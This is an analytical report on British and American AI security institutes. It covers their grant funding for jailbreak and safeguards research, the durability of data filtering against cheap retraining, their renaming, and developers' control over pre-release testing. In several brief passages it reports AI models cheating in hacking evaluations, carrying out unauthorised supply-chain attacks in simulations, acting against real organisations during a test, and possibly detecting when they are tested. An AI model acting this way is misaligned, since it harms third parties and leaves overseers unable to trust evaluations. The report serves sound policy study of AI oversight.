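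It also allowed others to correct an optimistic reading of the results. In the University of Oxford's announcement (2025), Stephen Casper of the UK institute said the filtered model had "no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". Resisting ten thousand steps of further training was a great improvement on earlier defences. But in October 2026 Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, used the published running times to estimate that undoing the safeguard would cost less than $100. Their estimate assumes that the attacker has suitable training text and knows how to use it.

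Maiwald and colleagues, some of whom work at the institute, tested filtering on models that learn from protein sequences instead of ordinary text. They trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins. Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral proteins, especially the larger models, but left their performance on other proteins largely unchanged. Further training on the viral proteins restored nearly all of the lost performance, for about $80 even with the largest model.

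These figures matter because, according to AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), developers have sometimes cited filtering to justify releasing a model's parameters. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025), from Scale AI, Princeton and other organisations, had already warned that a filtered model may still contain useful traces of what its developer tried to remove, and that filtering is not enough on its own.

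### Can outsiders check the institutes' claims?

The history of data filtering strengthens the main objection to secrecy. Researchers found the limits of that safeguard because they could obtain the models and experimental details. Outsiders cannot check the Trends Report's fortyfold improvement in the same way, so they could not tell if the testers had chosen an unusually weak older model. Davies himself has said that it is "pretty hard to track what's happening with jailbreaking" from the outside. The problem is worse when a government tells an institute to stop publishing altogether, as the US government reportedly told the American centre in 2026.

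Companies can also check an institute's findings. The two that reproduced the February attack could inspect their own systems more closely than any academic could, and they would have been glad to find an error by the institute.

This reply works well when the institute withholds the method for jailbreaking a named product, but badly when it compares models without naming them. A company can confirm a jailbreak of its own model, but neither the company nor a customer choosing between the two can confirm that a rival's model is 40 times harder to break. Companies may also be slower to challenge results that favor them. The institute could reduce the problem at little risk by naming models once their developers have withdrawn them. It could also give an independent laboratory confidential access to the attacks and let that laboratory publish its verdict without the method.

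## Who received the grants, and how much went to attack research?

Since 2024 the British institute has run four schemes that fund outside researchers. Only one, the £5 million Challenge Fund, listed safeguards among its subjects, and the institute does not appear to have published the fund's recipients. If the fund divided its money evenly among its four subjects, about 4% of the British grant money went to safeguards. The government probably spent more on attack research by employing its own red-teamers than by giving grants.

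| Scheme and launch | Total | Size of award | Who could apply | Subject | Published awards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic AI Safety Grants (May 2024) | £8.5 million, of which £4 million in the first phase | Up to £200,000 | UK organisations, with foreign partners | Risks from using AI across society | 20 projects |
| Bounty (November 2024) | Not stated | £2,000 for computing, then about £3,000 to £15,000 per task | Individuals and organisations | Tests of what AI agents can do on their own | None apparent |
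| Challenge Fund (March 2025) | £5 million | £50,000 to £200,000 | Universities and non-profits worldwide | Safeguards, control, alignment, societal resilience | None apparent |
| Alignment Project (July 2025) | £27 million, partly private | £50,000 to £1 million | Researchers worldwide | AI systems that act against people's intentions | 60 projects |

### Systemic AI Safety Grants

On 22 May 2024, at an AI summit in Seoul, Technology Secretary Michelle Donelan offered up to £8.5 million for research into how society could adapt to AI, according to the UK government's *Tech Secretary unveils £8.5 million research funding*. Two days earlier, the institute had reported that basic jailbreaks worked on the models it had tested. Computer Weekly's *UK government announces £8.5m in grants for AI safety research* covered both announcements, but the money was not for fixing jailbreaks.

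UK AISI had so far concentrated on the models themselves, but its *Systemic AI Safety Fast Grants* argued that the risks also depend on the systems and infrastructure in which people use the models. Its *Advancing the field of systemic AI safety* gives cyberattacks as an example. The institute's own tests show whether a model could help with an attack, while systemic research would examine how vulnerable critical infrastructure is to one. The institute's staff already red-teamed models, so the new grants paid for systemic research instead.

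Applications opened on 15 October 2024, with £4 million for a first phase of about 20 projects, according to the UK government's *Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely*. UK AISI received more than 300 applications. Outside reviewers cut them to 82, an expert panel assessed those, and the institute made the final choice. In April 2025, UK AISI's *Strengthening AI resilience* named the 20 winners, about one in 15 applicants.

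The institute published the project leaders and titles but not the size of each grant. Twenty grants of £200,000 would total £4 million, so if the institute spent the whole budget, most winners must have received close to the maximum.

None of the 20 titles mentions jailbreaks. The winners proposed to study topics such as judges' use of AI, synthetic data for driverless cars, and smart glasses and other wearables. The project closest to attack research is *The Safety of Operating Systems AI Agents*, led by Adel Bibi, Philip Torr and Adam Mahdi at Oxford. Agents that operate a computer can be hijacked, so the team may well have to attack some, although the rest of the title mentions only "Formulations, Evaluations, and Certification".

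Two other projects concern security or misuse but not jailbreaks. A team from Southampton, University College London and Queensland University of Technology is studying models that can work out where a photograph was taken, an ability that could help stalkers. A group at Imperial College London is working on ways to keep data confidential while a model processes it.

The government said the remaining £4.5 million would become available in later phases. By late October 2026, UK AISI's *Blog* listed no second phase.

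### The bounty

In November 2024, UK AISI opened a bounty for tests of whether an AI agent could complete risky tasks by itself, such as copying itself across the internet. Unlike the AI companies' own bounties, it was not for jailbreaks. The institute also wanted to buy or license agent scaffolding, the tools, prompts and error handling that help a model through a long task. Good scaffolding keeps testers from underestimating a model, but it does not bypass refusals.

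Applicants whose test designs passed the first stage received £2,000 for computing. The institute would then pay £100 to £200 per hour of development for each finished test that met the criteria, which it expected to total £3,000 to £15,000 per test. It did not state a total budget. Even 50 successful tests at £15,000 each would have cost £750,000, so the bounty was small compared with the other schemes.

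### The Challenge Fund

The UK government launched the Challenge Fund on 5 March 2025. Its announcement, *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund*, described the fund as the first created under the AI Security Institute to award grants. The institute had taken that name three weeks earlier, and it had already created at least one grant fund under its previous name.

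Business Wales' *Challenge Fund* lists safeguards, control, alignment and societal resilience as the fund's four subjects. Control means preventing an AI system from doing harm even if it tries to, and societal resilience means society's ability to withstand harm from AI. UK AISI's *Grants* mentions attackers who try to bypass safeguards and describes funding for research to strengthen protections. Work on new defences against jailbreaks clearly qualified, and work on attacks that revealed weaknesses probably did too.

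Only universities and non-profits, from any country, could apply. A non-profit such as FAR.AI could therefore have sought a grant to attack models, while security companies such as Gray Swan AI were excluded. Each shortlisted applicant refined its proposal with one of the institute's researchers, so the institute helped design the research as well as choose it.

In June 2025, UK AISI's *New updates to the AISI Challenge Fund* reported more than 100 applications in three months. The fund's earlier terms paid researchers only when a project ended, which is hard for a small organisation with salaries to pay, but by then the institute had switched to monthly payments in arrears.

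The government had promised to announce successful projects within 12 weeks, by 28 May 2025, but applications stayed open until 1 August. Contracts Finder (2025), the government's website for public contracts, carries notices of the fund from March and July. Both give 1 April 2026 as the start date, and neither names a recipient.

The institute announced the winners of the systemic grants and the Alignment Project on its blog, but not those of the Challenge Fund. This is only weak evidence that it never announced them, because the blog's index also lacks the institute's June 2025 update about the fund. The institute may have paid the grants without announcing them, or awarded fewer than it planned. Without a list of winners, outsiders can't identify any Challenge Fund project on jailbreaks, who received the grant or how much it was worth.

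### The Alignment Project

The institute's largest scheme concerns models' own conduct rather than misuse. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* sets applicants two questions: how to prevent AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even when they attempt them, and how to design systems that don't attempt them. This work overlaps in places with research on misuse, since a monitor built to catch a misbehaving agent might also catch a hijacked one.

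The UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* announced the project on 30 July 2025 with more than £15 million in funding. By February 2026, new partners had brought the total to £27 million. The backers include Canadian and Australian public bodies, the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences, and several companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, which offered up to £5 million in computing credits. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, more than the Challenge Fund's whole budget.

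UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 and chose 60. Government Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join AI Alignment project* reports that the 60 projects come from eight countries. If all £27 million went to those projects, the average award was £450,000, more than twice the Challenge Fund's maximum award. The average in cash may be lower because the total may include computing credits.

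The institute has published a full list of the winners. It and the winners' own institutions have described several of the projects, and none of these is about jailbreaks:

- LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is developing an AI system in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them.
- Dirk Bergemann of Yale, Stephen Morris of MIT and colleagues are applying the economics of incentives to AI, including the question of what a system should remember or forget.
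- Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are trying to make the results of training more predictable.
- Two further Stanford projects appear in Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*. Ben Van Roy is modelling mathematically how training can produce a dangerous system, and John Duchi leads a study of the data that agents need to reflect people's honest preferences.
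- In Germany, according to the ELLIS Institute (2026) in Tübingen, a grant from DSIT pays five researchers for two years to study whether models can tell when someone is testing them.

The Tübingen project could still help jailbreak testers. A model that refuses more firmly when it detects a test would seem safer than it is, and the institute would overestimate how long the model's safeguards can withstand jailbreaks.

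Some of the £27 million is Canadian rather than British public money. Amii (2026), a Canadian AI research institute, reported that the research programme of Canada's AI safety institute funded two Amii projects.

In February 2026 the institute said applications for a second round would open that summer. According to a later notice on UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*, the project is closed and "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", though the institute expects to offer other academic grants.

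### What share went to safeguards?

The Challenge Fund's £5 million would pay for 25 projects at the maximum grant of £200,000 or 100 at the minimum of £50,000. If the institute divided the money evenly among the four subjects, safeguards received £1.25 million, enough for six projects at the maximum or 25 at the minimum. But the institute never promised an even split, and it also welcomed proposals outside its priority areas.

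The Oxford project on operating-system agents might add up to £200,000, which makes £1.45 million. The three schemes with known budgets come to £36 million, counting only the first phase of the systemic grants:

£4 million + £5 million + £27 million = £36 million

£1.45 million ÷ £36 million ≈ 4%

If the whole Challenge Fund had gone to safeguards, the share would be about 14%. If none of it had, the share would be about 0.5%, all from the Oxford project. Leaving OpenAI's contribution out of the total raises the central estimate from 4% to about 5%. Counting only state money would raise it further, but the institute has not published what each backer gave.

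These figures probably overstate the money for attack research, since "safeguards" also covers building defences. They are also announced budgets, and the institute may have spent less.

Researchers could get larger grants from private sources. *Lin Li and Yarin Gal awarded $371k grant*, from the University of Oxford, describes a project to make models harder to jailbreak by training them against attacks. Coefficient Giving, an American philanthropic organisation, funded it with a grant worth £274,000. That is £74,000 above the Challenge Fund's limit and more than a fifth of the £1.25 million that all the safeguards projects together would receive under an even split.

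The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 recipients that shared more than $5 million, an average of roughly £340,000 each. The Forum is an industry body whose founders include OpenAI and Anthropic. The grants covered biosecurity, cybersecurity, synthetic content and tests of AI agents. Only some of this work bears on safeguards, but the awards were much larger than the Challenge Fund's.

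Giving attack research a small share of the grants may be sensible. Grantees do not get the access and weapons expertise that the institute relies on when it attacks models. Academics also need to publish, while the institute withholds the details of its most sensitive attacks.

That argument is weaker for open-weight models and public chatbots, which academics can attack as easily as the institute can. It is weakest for independent checks of the institute's own claims. A single £200,000 grant might pay a university to repeat some of the institute's timed attacks.

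### Salaries, contracts and prizes

The institute's own staff and their collaborators produced its best-known attacks, including the automated jailbreak of February 2026. Nine people at £145,000, the top of the pay scale below its senior leaders, would cost £1.3 million in salaries every year. That is slightly more than the estimated £1.25 million for all the Challenge Fund's safeguards grants. The institute has not published what its red team costs, but the estimate for the grants is less than 2% of the £66 million that DSIT planned for the institute in 2025/26 alone.

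Government bodies also commission research, setting the task themselves instead of funding projects that researchers propose. In August 2024, the Alan Turing Institute's *Defence and Security Grand Challenge AI Security Call for Proposals 2024* (2024) sought outside experts for projects of three to six months. Topics included the security of models and "Safeguards Analysis", and the institute expected the projects or related research to be in defence or national security. This is the clearest public example of an offer to buy safeguards research from outsiders, although it came from the institute's defence programme, not AISI.

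AISI has also commissioned research, not all of it on attacks. In 2024 it paid Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, to interview researchers about how far AI might automate their work.

The third route is competitions, which are cheap. In spring 2025 the security company Gray Swan AI ran a month-long contest called the UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge, in which members of the public attacked AI agents without knowing which models were behind them. Gray Swan (2025) reported a prize pool of $170,000 and listed the institute, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as supporters, but did not say how much each had paid.

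Even if the British state had paid for all the prizes, it would have spent about £130,000, less than one full Challenge Fund grant. The institute also co-sponsored the hijacking competition of late 2025, which offered $40,000 in prizes and drew about 272,000 attempts. That is about 15 cents in prize money per attempt, excluding the cost of running the contest and the models. No grant could buy that many attacks for the same money. But a competition rewards people for breaking the models in front of them, so they have little reason to spend months explaining why the attacks work or building a defence.

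### The American contrast

The American centre does not appear to have a grant scheme for outside attack research. It works through joint research agreements, such as those with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024 and one with Scale AI in 2025 that led to DualChem.

The centre has similarly contributed staff time to competitions. It co-judged the 2025 challenge, helping to decide which attacks counted, and later helped plan the analysis of the hijacking competition.

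The American centre's budget partly explains this. The Challenge Fund's £5 million is about $6.7 million, two-thirds of what the centre receives in a year, so a scheme of that size would leave little for testing models. Joint research lets a small office draw on the staff and equipment of much larger organisations, but it suits partners who can fund their own work. These are usually companies, some of which sell the models or the testing. A university group with a good idea for an attack but no budget has less to offer.

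Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* noted that the White House had called for similar funding a week before Britain launched the Alignment Project in July 2025. Both the call and the project concerned the behaviour of AI systems more than misuse.

American academics can also apply to the National Science Foundation for money to study jailbreaks. The foundation funds much of the country's university research in computing, and its general competitions let researchers choose their own subjects. Such a grant would not include the centre's help in designing the project or its contacts at the companies whose models the researchers wanted to attack.

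## Did state money turn jailbreak research towards national-security misuse?

The institutes have concentrated their own jailbreak tests on weapons, hacking and crime, but there is little sign that they led other researchers to do the same. British grants for safeguards research were too small to redirect many academics. Any influence must have come mainly from the people the state employed, the companies they worked with and the priorities that ministers set.

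### What the claim would have to show

The claim is that jailbreak researchers once tried to elicit harmful material of every kind, from insults to malware, and that government involvement narrowed their focus to biological and chemical weapons and serious hacking. To support it, evidence would have to show that the focus shifted after governments entered the field in 2023 and that developers' own policies do not explain the shift.

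Developers' policies partly determine the subjects of jailbreak research, because a jailbreak makes a model give help that its developer has tried to make it refuse. If a company builds an elaborate defence around biology but relies on basic training to prevent insults, a red-teamer will learn more from attacking the biology defence, whoever funds the work.

The models' progress is another possible cause. A jailbroken chatbot is little use to a weapon-maker if it gets microbiology questions wrong. The UK's AISI reported in its Trends Report that, in its tests, models first beat biologists with doctorates on open-ended questions at the beginning of 2024. Interest in biological misuse would probably have grown around then even without government encouragement.

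A government can also change the mix of research without any researcher changing subject. If it hires 20 people to test models on weapons questions while academics carry on as before, the share of work on national security rises.

### What academics tested in 2023 and 2024

Earlier academic tests covered a broad range of harms. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou et al., 2023) used harmful texts that ranged from profanity, threats and discrimination to misinformation and cybercrime. It focused on content that most developers already trained their models to refuse, which avoided the debate about what a model ought to refuse.

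In *HarmBench* (2024), the paper behind the benchmark that the UK institute used in its early tests, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues sorted harmful requests into seven subjects:

- hacking and other cybercrime;
- chemical and biological weapons, and drugs;
- copyright violations;
- misinformation;
- harassment and bullying;
- other illegal activities;
- general harm.

The 510 requests drew on the usage policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Inflection, and 100 of them concerned copyright. The governments' later priorities were two of the seven subjects in the academic tests from the start, so the question is whether their share grew.

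In October 2024, almost a year after the institutes began, *AgentHarm* extended this kind of test to AI agents and a wider range of harms. It has 10 basic tasks in each of 11 categories, including fraud, self-harm, harassment, hate and disinformation. Cybercrime and terrorism, the two categories closest to national security, make up 20 of the 110 tasks.

Academics do not appear to have abandoned this range. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) still treats HarmBench as a standard benchmark and recommends it for improving safety training. This is modest evidence, because a review is a better guide to which tests researchers have built than to which ones they currently run.

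### What ministers said when they changed the names

Rishi Sunak's government gave the UK institute a wide remit. In *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* (November 2023), the government said the institute would explore all the risks, from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to humanity losing control of AI. In the institute's founding paper, DSIT listed discrimination and biased outputs among the subjects of the first evaluations, alongside AI's potential to help criminals and weapon-makers, the strength of safeguards, and loss of control.

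The AI Safety Institute did some research on bias. In February 2024 it described a test in which a model played a teenager's friend and gave career advice. When the teenager liked French and history and had affluent parents, the model recommended becoming a diplomat 93% of the time. When the parents were less affluent, it did so 13% of the time and usually suggested becoming a historian instead. The institute also found that newer image generators still produced stereotyped pictures of people.

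Peter Kyle, Technology Secretary in the Labour government that followed Sunak's, announced the institute's new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. The UK government said in *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* that the name reflected a focus on "serious AI risks with security implications", such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". It would work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory and start a criminal misuse team with the Home Office.

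Kyle added that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that it had focused on security from the start. Ten days later, in a written statement to Parliament titled AI Security Institute, Kyle said the new name better reflected priorities the team had "always focussed on". That claim is hard to reconcile with the founding paper or the career-advice test, but it is much more accurate for the institute's jailbreak work.

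The reference to freedom of speech is odd, because the founding paper's evaluation priorities include bias but not free speech. Ministers may have had an American audience in mind. *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* (Meyer, 2025) describes the change as part of a British effort to align with President Trump. That week Britain and the United States both refused to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit, where Vice President JD Vance said he had not come to talk about AI safety. The timing makes Meyer's reading plausible, but the government denied any substantive change and gave its own reasons for rejecting the declaration.

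The American renaming four months later was more openly political. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The department then told the centre to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Carvao (2025) found the language somewhat contradictory because Lutnick promised both to hold AI systems to national security standards and to keep such standards from limiting innovators.

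Both governments had now said in writing that security came first, and some later choices fit that priority. According to FedScoop, the American government picked chemistry for DualChem after Scale AI asked which area of national security to begin with, so the two sides had already ruled out everyday harms. Three weeks after its renaming, UK AISI opened its Challenge Fund and gave cyberattacks and AI misuse as examples of what the fund would pay for. The previous year's grants had gone to subjects such as judges' use of AI. Companies' defences are also strongest in biology, as one would expect if governments had been pressing them to work on it.

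### What changed inside the UK institute

The renaming removed one subject from the institute's remit and added resources to another. Most of the others stayed.

| Subject | Before February 2025 | Since February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Tested since 2023 | Tested, with months of attacks on companies' safeguards |
| Hacking | Tested since 2023 | Tested, including the safeguards of new models |
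| Fraud and other crime | Jailbreak requests written with advice from the Home Office | A dedicated team working with the Home Office |
| Persuasion and disinformation | A founding priority | Studied through models' influence on voters and other users |
| Bias and discrimination | Tested in career advice and generated images | Outside the remit |
| Models' own harmful conduct | Tested through what agents could do alone | The red team's main published subject since November 2025 |

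Meyer's claim that the institute was "no longer keeping an eye on societal risks" turned out to be too strong. The AI Security Institute has since published research on its blog about whether chatbots mislead voters, how models persuade people, and why they flatter them. But no title on the blog since the renaming mentions bias or discrimination.

When the institute stopped studying bias, the change had little effect on jailbreak research, because the institute had never used jailbreaks to study bias. The model that steered poorer teenagers away from diplomacy did so without a jailbreak, in an ordinary conversation with a user who wanted help.

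"National-security misuse" is also too narrow a description of what the government wanted, as the new criminal misuse team shows. AISI's *How will AI enable the crimes of the future?* gives cybercrime, social engineering (tricking people into giving something away) and impersonation scams as examples. These are mostly ordinary crimes against individuals and businesses, although a hostile state could use the same methods.

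### Which came first?

The dates are evidence against a turn towards national-security misuse in 2025. In February 2024, a year before it was renamed the AI Security Institute, the AI Safety Institute limited its misuse work to two areas, chemistry and biology, and hacking. It did so in the same document that described the career-advice test, which put bias under a separate heading. In October 2024 the institute explained that it had chosen these areas because harm there could be particularly large in scale.

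The institute's 2024 jailbreak tests were broader, using HarmBench as well as questions on what it called "particular capabilities of concern". The jailbreak results it has published since mostly concern biology and hacking, so its focus did narrow somewhat around the time of the renaming.

The shift towards national-security misuse probably owes more to the state of companies' defences than to the institute's new name. Simple attacks had already worked on almost every HarmBench request, so there was little new to test there, while in 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic invited the institute to attack their new defences against biological misuse.

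Developers had also identified these dangers early. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, several weeks before the Bletchley summit, tied stronger safeguards to the risk that a model could help with catastrophic misuse. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published that December, tracked hacking and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, as well as persuasion and models acting on their own.

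The question of influence remains open because companies and governments had been talking since the spring of 2023 and were not forming their views separately. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, Britain and its partners agreed that AI models should not have certain capabilities unless developers took precautions. Ilott and Leung noted that the negotiated text mentioned help with chemical and biological weapons. At the same summit, 16 companies promised to identify and manage the risks of their models. From then on, a company's policy on biological weapons was partly a promise to governments, so it doesn't reliably show what the company would have done alone.

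A better test is to look at subjects where the state's priorities differ from the companies' lists of catastrophic risks, such as fraud and child sexual abuse images. The British government gave both new prominence in February 2025 for reasons of ordinary policing. If the state could redirect outside jailbreak research, attacks aimed at those subjects should have become more common. The UK institute did publish a way of testing models' help with fraud and cybercrime in early 2026. But FAR.AI's public ranking of safeguards that summer covered weapons and hacking, not fraud, and those subjects match the developers' concerns at least as well as the British government's. This suggests that the companies had more influence on outside research, though a single ranking is weak evidence.

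### Fourteen posts from the red team

The red-team page of the UK institute, AISI, lists 14 posts from February 2025 to November 2026. All six posts from February to October 2025 are about misuse or security, which fits the claim that state money turned research towards national-security misuse. Of the eight posts since then, only the February 2026 post on automated jailbreaks is about either. The other seven are about models' own conduct, such as cheating in tests, or the systems that monitor it.

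| Period | Misuse or security | Models' own conduct or its monitoring | Own conduct, counting posts labelled "Control" |
|---|---|---|---|
| February to October 2025 | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| November 2025 to November 2026 | 1 | 7 | 8 |

The last column corrects for a change of labels. In 2025 the institute filed four related posts under "Control". It has not used that label since, and in July 2026 it filed a post about its "Control Red Team" under the red-team label. With the control posts included, the shift is smaller but still large, as work on models' own conduct rises from three posts in nine to eight in nine.

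The institute's research moved in the opposite direction from the one its new name suggested. Meyer wrote in February 2025 that the institute no longer appeared to be concerned with AI "running amok", but within two years most of its red team's publications were about that risk. The institute's largest grant scheme, the Alignment Project, has the same emphasis.

The tally leaves out a good deal of research by other teams at the institute, which kept publishing on misuse. They evaluated new models' hacking ability, published two studies in October 2026 of safeguards on biological AI tools, and worked on child sexual abuse images. A count of the whole blog would fit the ministers' description of a security institute much better. Most of those posts measure what a model could help somebody do, not how easily a user can get past its refusals.

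The tally also counts posts rather than hours of work. The results of the red team's attacks on GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 appeared in the developers' system cards but not in a post on the red-team page. The AI Security Institute warned in its research agenda that it could not publish the full scope of its methods and objectives because the work was sensitive. Publishing a new way past a biology safeguard is more dangerous than publishing an account of a model cheating in a test, so the posts probably understate the work on misuse. They are good evidence that the red team took up a new subject, but not that it stopped working on misuse.

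### What the critics wanted back

Most of the British criticism in February 2025 was about dropping work on everyday harms. According to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body, pointed to scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and warned that neglecting such risks could turn the public against AI. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking charity Full Fact feared that the government would leave decisions about training data to the largest internet platforms.

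According to UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*, the Ada Lovelace Institute called addressing national security risks "an essential duty of any government". But it objected that the government had promised to deal with a wider set of harms through the AI Safety Institute, and that it was now unclear who would do so.

Kyle (2025) defended the narrower remit in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons committee on science and technology. He wrote that it matched what the public expected of such a body, and that his department dealt with bias elsewhere, for example through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports work on solutions to bias and discrimination, and through its work on AI assurance, meaning ways of checking that a system is trustworthy. He also argued that the AI abilities most relevant to national security had clearly grown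 over the previous 18 months.

There is a good case for this division of labour when public bodies have limited resources. National-security tests need secrets that governments hold, whereas a university could repeat the career-advice test with an ordinary account.

But neither programme in Kyle's letter is a body that tests leading models for bias before release. Universities rarely see models at that stage, when developers can still change them easily. The critics were right that some work had been lost, but that work evaluated models in ordinary use and was not jailbreak research.

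They would have made a stronger case on jailbreaks by pointing out that safeguards in 2025 were much weaker outside biology. Someone who wants help harassing a former partner benefits from that weakness. The institute has published far more about attacks on the biology defences, so companies face less outside pressure over harms that affect more people. Governments did not create this imbalance, but they have done little to correct it. A defender of the narrow remit could reply that limited expert time should go first to requests that could lead to thousands of deaths.

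Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, accepted in *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* that security risks deserved attention but doubted that the UK institute would be strict enough. Khlaaf warned against superficial scrutiny that would clear AI systems for military use too early, and wanted evaluators kept apart from industry partnerships. The government had announced its agreement with Anthropic on the same day as the UK institute's new name. Khlaaf's criticism is more about the institute's independence than about which risks it studies, so the institute could meet it without testing for bias at all.

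Ayesha Bhatti of the Center for Data Innovation criticised the renaming from the opposite side in ITIF's *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions* (2025). She thought the institute already focused too much on risk and should have become a centre for best practice in using AI.

American reactions were calmer, perhaps because people had expected worse. MacKenzie's *UK Renames AI Institute Following Paris Summit* quoted Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), as saying of the British change that "the title above the door may change, but the work needs to go on". When the US government renamed its own institute that June, ARI welcomed the continuation of its core mission. Carson saw safety and security as closely linked. The 2026 incident in which AI agents acted against real organisations during one of the UK institute's hacking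 tests supports this view, because a test of misuse led to misconduct by the models themselves.

### How far the claim holds

The claim is partly right for Britain in 2024 and 2025. The institute brought weapons inspectors and experienced attackers to two subjects that academic tests had covered among many others, and it spent months helping companies strengthen their biological defences. This surely deepened research on those subjects. But the institute had chosen them by February 2024, a few months after its launch, so the emphasis came before its renaming. The claim is a poor description of the red team's published work since November 2025.

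In the United States, the centre's official remit has supported this claim since June 2025, but its published research supports it less well. Its best-known attacks concern agent hijacking, not misuse, and NIST has said such work is meant to protect American companies from security risks. Its published jailbreak results come mostly from assessments of Chinese models, a choice driven more by rivalry with China than by any judgement about which misuse is most dangerous. DualChem, the clearest American case of the state choosing a misuse subject, appeared only in October 2026 and tested how models answer ambiguous questions without a jailbreak.

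For the academic field as a whole, the claim remains unproven. Researchers still use the broad benchmarks, and the state has named no jailbreak project that its Challenge Fund paid for. A count of jailbreak papers since 2022, sorted by subject and funder, could test the claim. If government-funded papers moved towards weapons and hacking sooner than other papers, state money probably had an effect. If both moved together, company policy and the growing ability of the models would be more likely causes.

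## Who decides what the institutes may test and publish?

AI developers decide which unreleased models the UK institute may test, but the White House briefly took that decision from them in September 2026. The American centre depends more on the US government than on companies. As of November 2026, it had stopped publishing its research, and its staff were reporting informally to a White House office.

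### What consent does to candour

An institute without legal powers tests what companies hand over, on terms the companies accept. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, write that the UK institute relies on the goodwill of the leading developers and that only legislation could change this. A developer can limit a test by choosing which version to send and when. The institutes received o1 without some of its planned protections, and the British testers had little time to attack Fable 5.

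Testers who depend on a company's consent have a reason to be tactful, since a company they embarrass may withhold its next model. They could distort the public record without suppressing anything, by leaving out names or leaving bad results for the company to report in its own system card. The UK institute had tested more than 30 systems by December 2025, but the titles on AISI's blog up to then name only two, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* counted two detailed evaluations when it was written. Outsiders can't tell whether the other results went unpublished because they were dull, confidential or awkward.

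Relying on developers' consent also means that companies that cooperate get more of the bad publicity. Most of the published weaknesses are in Anthropic's and OpenAI's models because those companies allowed government testing. Yet in FAR.AI's tests in the summer of 2026, the two companies' models were much harder to break than those of Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI. A developer with weak safeguards can avoid a government finding before launch by not inviting the government to test its model.

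The institute's conduct in 2026 is the best evidence for its independence. On 28 September, four days after the press reported that the White House had asked OpenAI to hold back new models, the institute published its finding that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations. The institute named the model in the title even though it had a great deal to lose at the time. In July it had reported that models cheated in all its evaluations of hacking ability.

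Voluntary arrangements may also give testers better access. In 2025 the companies gave testers far more than a public account, including unfinished safeguards and help from their own engineers. A law could require a company to hand over a model, but it would be hard to write one that required engineers to be helpful. If compelled, companies might supply only what the law listed and have lawyers check every conversation. The institute has not asked for such powers. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), published on 12 October, says the institute is not seeking to mandate requirements for developers and wants to contribute its expertise to shared standards.

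Needing developers' consent probably does little to limit the institute's candour about individual models, but it limits comparisons between them more. The institute has published several findings unwelcome to developers, but its best-known comparison of two models' safeguards names neither model.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that the institute rely less on early access to models. It could support British companies that test AI, help the government decide what to require when buying such tests, and research ways of verifying what AI agents have done. They advise it not to become a research funder, although its grant schemes already amounted to tens of millions of pounds.

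### The White House request of September 2026

The American government had already restricted foreign access to models in June 2026, when it imposed temporary export restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 that in effect barred foreign users. It acted after the Commerce Department raised concerns that people could bypass the models' guardrails, according to Jones (2026) in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*. The government later lifted the restrictions, but in July Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access* that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

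On 1 September Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1, a model for cybersecurity and life sciences, and offered it only to some American organisations. For the first time, it did not submit a model to the UK institute. Anthropic said it was coordinating with the American government to extend access to more partners, including foreign ones. The Cabinet Office said only that the institute continued to work closely with companies, "including Anthropic". *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) reports that the decision prompted fears of growing protectionism among American developers.

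Two days later OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which the UK institute did test. Forkast's coverage of the model already included the institute's findings from simulated supply-chain attacks. OpenAI had given Astra the highest rating for hacking ability on its own risk scale, so a model's danger does not explain why the institute received one model and not the other.

| Model | Launch | UK institute's access before launch |
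|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 1 September 2026, American organisations only | None |
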